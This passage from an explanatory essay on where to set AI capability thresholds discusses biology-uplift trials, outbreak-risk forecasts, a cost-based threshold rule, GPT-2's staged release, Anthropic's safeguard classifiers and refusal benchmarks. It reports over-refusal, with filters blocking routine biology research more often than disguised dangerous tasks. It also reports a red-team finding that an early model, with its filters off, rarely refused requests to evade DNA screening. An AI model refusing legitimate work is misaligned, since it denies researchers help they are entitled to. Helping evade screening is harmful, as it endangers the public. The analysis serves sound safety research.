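A rough calculation indicates how much more. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. The figure of 25 is probably too high, because the people who chose workable plans may also have been more skilled. If the number completing all three core tasks also doubled, it would reach about 10% of the AI group. That would be a real increase, but the share would still be far below the 27% that forecasters had expected for mid-2025. The calculation does not include any improvement in the advice on other tasks.

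After learning the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They had overestimated the 2025 models and may now have overcorrected.

Other evidence from 2026 comes from two uplift trials that Anthropic ran with Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biology scenarios. Biologists with the model did better than those with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable. The trials tested trained people on written work rather than laboratory work, so they neither confirm nor overturn the result for novices.

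Knowledge tests have become less informative because the models are so far ahead of experts. On a newer test about human pathogens, a score of 31% beats the median expert, and the models compared in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored between 48% and 61%. Anthropic called this situation the "zone of ambiguity". SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's latest model highly capable in biology, but with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

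Companies still have to judge the risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that working scientists use AI heavily but benefit less from it in the laboratory. Both can be true, because a modest benefit to many people could still be a serious risk if the harm is large enough.

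### From laboratory success to an epidemic

Even a perfect trial would measure only one step. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine repeats of the trial with different results and to estimate the risk of a large outbreak in each case.

| Share completing the core tasks in the imagined repeat | Median estimate of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

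Tenfold higher success raises the estimated risk only about fourfold. Forecasters seem to regard laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

This flat relationship makes a capability threshold hard to place. Suppose a government will accept a risk of 0.5%. Interpolating between the rows, it would set the threshold at 15% success. If the true risks are half as large, the right threshold is about 38%. If they are twice as large, the risk is already 0.6% at 5% success, and no threshold in this range is low enough. With Redwood Research's guesses about AI takeover, a much larger disagreement about risk moved the threshold far less, because risk rose steeply with capability.

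The forecasters disagreed by much more than a factor of two. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates of the baseline risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. But the median moved only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 people who answered again did not change their estimate.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) explicitly converts capability into risk for attacks by individuals or very small groups. Its model multiplies estimates of how many people have various backgrounds, how many could make a virus, how many of those the authorities would stop, how many would try, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people it would kill.

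He then supposed that AI enabled a further 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. The number of people able to make such a virus grew about elevenfold, but the risk grew only about sevenfold because the newly capable people were on average less likely to attempt an attack.

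This scenario's gain of 10 percentage points is larger than the roughly 7 points consistent with the counts in Active Site's trial, which used a virus simpler to make than influenza. So mid-2025 models probably did not give novices that much help within eight weeks. But even if a trial did find such a gain, Righetti's risk estimates would be very uncertain. His 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it, so the risk with the more capable AI could be no higher than his central estimate without it. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower central estimates, of 0.1% before the change and 0.6% after it.

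Better trials would only partly narrow this range. They can measure how many people are able to do the work but not how many would want to, and attacks of this kind are too rare for anyone to estimate the second number well from past cases.

### The same model with different safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also considered a much more extreme case, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, or 0.4% if two measures were in place. Companies would have to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material would have a legal duty to screen their customers and orders.

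The capability is the same in both estimates, but one estimate is three times the other. The measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. AI could still add more than 0.1 points with the measures in place, because screening would also stop some people who never used AI. If screening alone cut the baseline to 0.2%, for example, AI would be adding 0.2 points.

Safeguards can also change much faster than capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though it still bars work such as virology. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users can use the version with the looser ones. Both would get the same score on a knowledge test run without the safeguards.

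A model's own refusals, the second line of defence behind its filters, can weaken without any distinct jump in its knowledge of biology. This happened with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio tested it with the outer layer of filters switched off and asked for help in evading DNA screening. The model rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users were never exposed to the weakness.

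In his METR post, Righetti advises building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Four new frontier models came out while his own trial was running, so he proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. He considers this reasonable only where a company can still tighten the safeguards afterwards, which rules out downloadable models.

### A rise in risk without a reversal

None of these studies found a reversal. In both surveys and in Righetti's model, estimated risk rises with capability without falling first. The Active Site trial measured what novices can do and did not measure risk.

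AI's overall effect on epidemics could still have a turning point, because the surveys asked only about epidemics that people cause, and the same knowledge of virology could help to prevent or contain natural ones. Suppose, for illustration, that natural epidemics of this size have a 2% chance of starting each year and that AI cuts this by a quarter, or 0.5 percentage points. If misuse adds 0.95 points, as in the experts' extreme case without safeguards, AI makes the world more dangerous overall. If safeguards limit the increase to 0.2 points, AI makes it safer. The model would have the same score on every biology test in both cases, but it would be past the turning point only in the first.

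## What a misplaced threshold costs in each direction

A company has to set its thresholds while it is still unsure of the capability level at which the risk reverses, so it will usually act too early or too late. Acting too early restricts a model that would have done more good than harm, while acting too late exposes people to a danger that safeguards could have reduced. How far below its best estimate the company should set the threshold depends on how these two harms compare and how uncertain the estimate is.

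### A rule for choosing the threshold

Suppose a capability helps at first and harms later, and forecasters' median estimate is that the change comes when AI can do tasks that take a person 100 hours. Let E be the loss for each doubling of task length by which a company acts too early, and L the loss for each doubling by which it acts too late.

Now imagine raising the threshold by a hundredth of a doubling. If the crossing lies above the threshold, the company acts slightly less early and saves E/100. If the crossing lies below it, the company acts slightly later and loses L/100. Raising the threshold is worthwhile as long as the chance that the crossing lies above it, times E, is greater than the chance that the crossing lies below it, times L. The higher the threshold goes, the likelier it is that the crossing lies below, so at some point the two sides balance. Expected cost is lowest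 there, and

chance that the crossing lies below the threshold = E / (E + L)

If acting late is 19 times as bad as acting early, this chance is 1/20, so the company should set the threshold at the 5th percentile of its forecast. On a normal curve, that is 1.645 standard deviations below the median. With a standard deviation of one doubling, the threshold is 100 / 2^1.645, or about 32 hours.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Best threshold | Expected cost there | Expected cost of a threshold at 100 hours |
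|---|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling | 57 hours | 1.0E | 4.0E |
| One doubling | 32 hours | 2.1E | 8.0E |
| Two doublings | 10 hours | 4.1E | 16.0E |

A company that used its median estimate as the threshold would have an expected cost almost four times as high as necessary. The table also shows that better forecasting, which reduces the uncertainty from two doublings to one, saves about 2.1E and raises the threshold from 10 hours to 32. If task length doubles every four months, the company can wait six to seven months longer before it acts.

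People who agree about the forecast can still want very different thresholds. With an uncertainty of one doubling, someone who thinks setting the threshold too late is four times as bad as setting it too early would choose 56 hours, while someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad would choose 20 hours.

These thresholds include no margin for slow safeguards or weak tests. A company that also needed the earlier 9.5-fold safety buffer would set its alert at about 3.4 hours for the 32-hour threshold and about one hour for the 10-hour threshold.

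### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that each further doubling of lateness adds the same damage. But an irreversible catastrophe might follow as soon as models pass the crossing, and being slightly late would then be as bad as being very late. Suppose this catastrophe does as much harm as acting 100 doublings too early, and the forecast's standard deviation is one doubling. The best threshold is then about 15 hours, which leaves about a 1 in 300 chance of being late. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the best threshold is 9 hours, and the chance is about 1 in 3,700. No AI forecaster has a long enough record to show that such small probabilities are right.

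The harm from a misplaced threshold can also be out of proportion to the error when nothing irreversible happens. In the six-level example from the start, risk is lowest at level 2. Compared with stopping there, stopping one level too low leads to one more incident per decade, stopping one level too high leads to half an incident more, and stopping three levels too high leads to seven more. Small errors in either direction therefore add few incidents, but the number rises steeply as the threshold is set further above the turning point.

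Forecasters may misjudge how uncertain they are. Suppose they report an uncertainty of one doubling when two would be right. The company sets the threshold at 32 hours and thinks it has a 5% chance of being late, but the real chance is about 21%. Its expected cost is 6.3E, compared with 4.1E if they had reported two doublings. If they report two doublings when one would be right, the expected cost is 3.3E instead of 2.1E. Overstating the uncertainty adds 1.2E to the expected cost here, while understating it adds 2.2E. Forecasters who missed the date of a virology score by at least five years probably understated their uncertainty.

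The company may also weigh the losses differently from everyone else. If it bears all the loss from acting early but only a tenth of the loss from acting late, L falls from 19E to 1.9E in its own calculation, and its preferred threshold rises from 32 hours to 76. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, because companies can impose the harm on other people and regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy.

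### How older industries set limits

Koessler and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a balance between false negatives, where people wrongly judge a risk acceptable, and false positives, where they wrongly judge it too high. They recommend a larger margin of safety for more serious and less reversible harms. The Dutch nuclear industry already has stricter limits for deadlier accidents. The limit is a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times less likely.

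AI companies have no standard figure to copy from older industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance varies between industries and countries from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from elsewhere, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits. Shipping regulators tried to, taking the ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and using company revenue to estimate the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. The estimated benefit would then be too low, and the threshold too strict.

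Many industries use two limits instead of one. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. An AI company could require further tests or a regulator's approval in the middle range, so that less would depend on exactly where one uncertain line is drawn.

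For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They advise against basing decisions on risk estimates alone, because the estimates are still unreliable and a strict limit gives a company a reason to underestimate the risk. But a limit chosen in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

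### How the direction of reversal changes the errors

When a capability helps first and harms later, a company that acts late risks the disaster that the threshold was supposed to prevent. A company that acts early gives up some of the help, which can include help with safety. If Carlsmith is right about the sweet spot, a halt just below it would give up the AI-driven research that could make the next systems safer. People who count only lost profits and convenience when they estimate the harm of acting early will therefore set the threshold too low.

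For a capability that harms first and helps later, trusting it too early is the dangerous mistake. Suppose a hospital will start to rely on some software once its capability reaches a threshold, and the forecast of the crossing point again has a median of 100 and a standard deviation of one doubling. If relying on the software a doubling too early does 19 times as much harm as waiting a doubling too long, the threshold belongs at the 95th percentile, which is about 313. The earlier answer was 32. The forecast and the ratio of harms are the same in both cases, so the almost tenfold difference comes from the direction of the reversal.

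A halt can also be dangerous here. In the earlier hospital example, staff working alone let through 5 of every 100 wrong doses, but they stop checking once the software catches 80. If the managers freeze the software when it catches 85, 15 wrong doses keep reaching patients. The managers could withdraw it, which would bring the number back to 5 if the staff resume their old checks. Or they could keep improving it, in the hope that it will eventually let through only 1.

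The software may never get beyond 90, in which case pressing on leaves 10 wrong doses reaching patients. That is fewer than if the managers froze it, but twice as many as if they withdrew it. If we ignore the harm done along the way, they should press on only when they think the chance of reaching 99 is above 5/9, or about 56%.

People often cannot easily withdraw an AI capability. Staff may have lost the skill of checking doses, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. Developers must then choose between staying near the peak of risk and pressing on. If Cotton-Barratt's curve is right, this problem applies to AI as a whole, because a pause at mild superintelligence would keep the world at the level where safety takes the most effort. But for software, slow patching can eliminate the safer region beyond the peak, and developers who press on would then only add to the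 danger.

### GPT-2: caution that cost little

OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 is an early case of a company acting before it knew whether a model was dangerous. OpenAI worried that people would misuse the model's writing, so it published four versions one at a time, from smallest to largest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that this "staged release" left time to study risks and benefits between versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three largest versions.

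| Parameters | Release in 2019 | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | – |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse by November. The largest model's text was only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's, which made the company more inclined to publish the model. But comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large total increase. The largest model's credibility score was 0.19 points higher than the previous version's, but 0.84 points higher than that of the version public in May.

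Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's tool for detecting GPT-2's text was about 95% accurate, but the company's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI then published the full model without a detector that accurate.

OpenAI's delay in releasing the largest GPT-2 model probably prevented little misuse. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But the delay also did little harm to research, since researchers waited about nine months for the largest model and had the smaller ones in the meantime. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned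 "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic took a similar precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3. These were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 could do this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that the model needed the protections.

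Anthropic had decided to act early before it had those results, because it wanted the safeguards ready before a model definitely required them and expected to need practice in improving them. It also kept the option of switching them off if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Acting too early does less harm when a company can reverse the decision.

The safeguards included stricter security for the model's weights. They also included classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the drawbacks of a research version of the classifiers and of its successor.

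| | Research version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |

The research version of Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that the research version's drawbacks limited how practical it was to deploy. Anthropic described the compute needed for the classifiers it used in May 2025 only as "moderate", and in February 2026 it judged that it had put the whole set of safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

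It is still unclear whether Opus 4 needed these precautions. Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices from models of about the same age, which is some evidence, though not conclusive, that Anthropic acted early. The decision still looks reasonable under the threshold rule, because when E is small and L may be very large, a company should expect most of its precautions to prove unnecessary.

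### Research that safeguards block

The average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused most. At a rate of 0.05%, a model wrongly refuses 500 of every million harmless requests. If 1% of those million requests concern biology and all the wrong refusals fall on them, the model refuses one harmless biology request in 20.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5 and passed them to a weaker model. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. The caution therefore mostly hurt biologists, while everyone else got the model sooner. Even after loosening the blocks in August, Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

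In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such refusals at least fall on the right requests. They gave AI agents 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 invented tasks that hid a danger in an attached file. One routine task was a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One dangerous task was a request for a way to produce an unnamed protein that could be identified as toxic only from the attached sequence.

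Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusals ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones. Almost every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had processed the problem, and the filters seemed to react to words such as "pathogen". The test was deliberately hard for the filters, because the routine tasks often contained alarming words and the dangerous ones avoided them. The results are good evidence that an attacker can disguise a request, but they do not measure the share of ordinary biology work that filters block.

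A model that refuses more requests is not necessarily safer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks with three kinds of target, ranging from ordinary human proteins to toxins and tightly regulated pathogens. Some models refused almost nothing, and one refused about 95%. To measure how well each model distinguished risky tasks from harmless ones, the paper subtracted its refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the riskiest. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without refusing more of the riskiest requests.

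Even the riskiest of these tasks had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them was not clearly right. Still, the results suggest that companies can often reduce both kinds of error at once with a better classifier.

The loss to researchers also depends on which other models they can use. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to explain a technique for removing human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four models with downloadable weights answered, for between 4 cents and 99 cents, and Quick, an expert on the subject, graded the best of their answers above Claude Opus 5's. This was a single question, but a researcher in that position loses minutes rather than a project. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a vaccine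 designer who was refused help, got it from DeepSeek instead, and then wondered what the safeguard had achieved.

Alternatives of this kind reduce both harms in the threshold rule. If an equally good model will answer, a refusal does little to harm a scientist or stop an attacker. Strict safeguards do the most good and the most harm on a model with abilities people cannot get elsewhere. None of these sources measures how much research the refusals have delayed or prevented, so E for biology is still largely a guess.

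### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

A company that acts too early might also make people less likely to believe the next warning, which could do far more harm than blocking a few requests. Suppose a true warning will come later, and governments could prevent a disaster by acting on it. If a false alarm now cuts the chance that they act from 80% to 70%, the expected harm from acting early rises by a tenth of the harm the disaster would do.

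Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI. Etzioni complained about the fanfare, which shows that an expert can find a warning overblown, but he still supported the gradual release. Anthropic had difficulty making a case to others while it was unsure itself. That example is more relevant, but it concerns ambiguous warnings, which may persuade nobody even when they are right.

How a company describes its precaution probably affects how much credibility it loses if the precaution turns out to be unnecessary. Anthropic said it did not know whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, so it made no false claim about the danger even if the model did not need them. A company that wrongly announced that its model had definitely crossed the threshold would lose more credibility.

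### Whether postponing failure makes it worse

So far, the only drawbacks of early safeguards have been lost benefits and perhaps lost credibility. *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), argues that safeguards could also increase the harm itself. It describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would fall from a greater height.

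The argument about AI has the same structure. It assumes that a serious failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. The conclusion is that people should expect these measures to make things worse and should not adopt them.

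The argument that safeguards can do harm depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose an AI system would fail at a power of 1 and do 1 unit of damage, while safeguards would postpone the failure to a power of 8, where it would do 8 units. If failure is certain either way, the safeguards are harmful. If they reduce the chance of failure to 10%, the expected damage is 0.8 units and they are worthwhile. They break even at 12.5%, where the expected damage is 1 unit with or without them.

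Cappelen and colleagues call this reply optimism, and they doubt that safeguards can improve fast enough. Safeguards depend on fallible people, such as regulators and programmers. Near-perfect safety also needs precise control, while a powerful system can do great damage almost at random. Even if AI strengthened safety and danger equally, danger would sometimes outpace safety for a while, and the later this happened, the more damage it would do. These arguments suggest that failure is hard to avoid for ever, but they don't show that it is certain.

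Another reply is to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures do this. For example, handles fixed to the rock would help her climb higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, so falling from higher up might hurt her less. They think such measures become harder to build as AI grows more powerful, and some harms, such as deaths, cannot be undone.

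A critic could object that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously right. They reply that nobody can be sure later AI disasters will happen whether or not the first is prevented. A small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one, and a good safety record might attract money that brings the larger one sooner.

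If the relationship between capability and risk reverses, failures get worse with capability over only part of the range. When a capability reduces risk at first, a stronger system is safer until the turning point, so postponing a failure can reduce the damage. The same is true when a capability raises risk at first, once that risk has peaked. The argument is most worrying where risk is already rising with capability and developers can continue because of safeguards.

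A LessWrong post about *AI Safety* objects that the climbing example fits badly with the main measure many people worried about AI propose, which is to pause or stop. A threshold that triggers a halt keeps the climber at four feet. One that triggers a filter may instead help the climber go higher, as chalk does. Broad biology blocks, for example, let Anthropic release Fable 5 sooner, by weeks or months.
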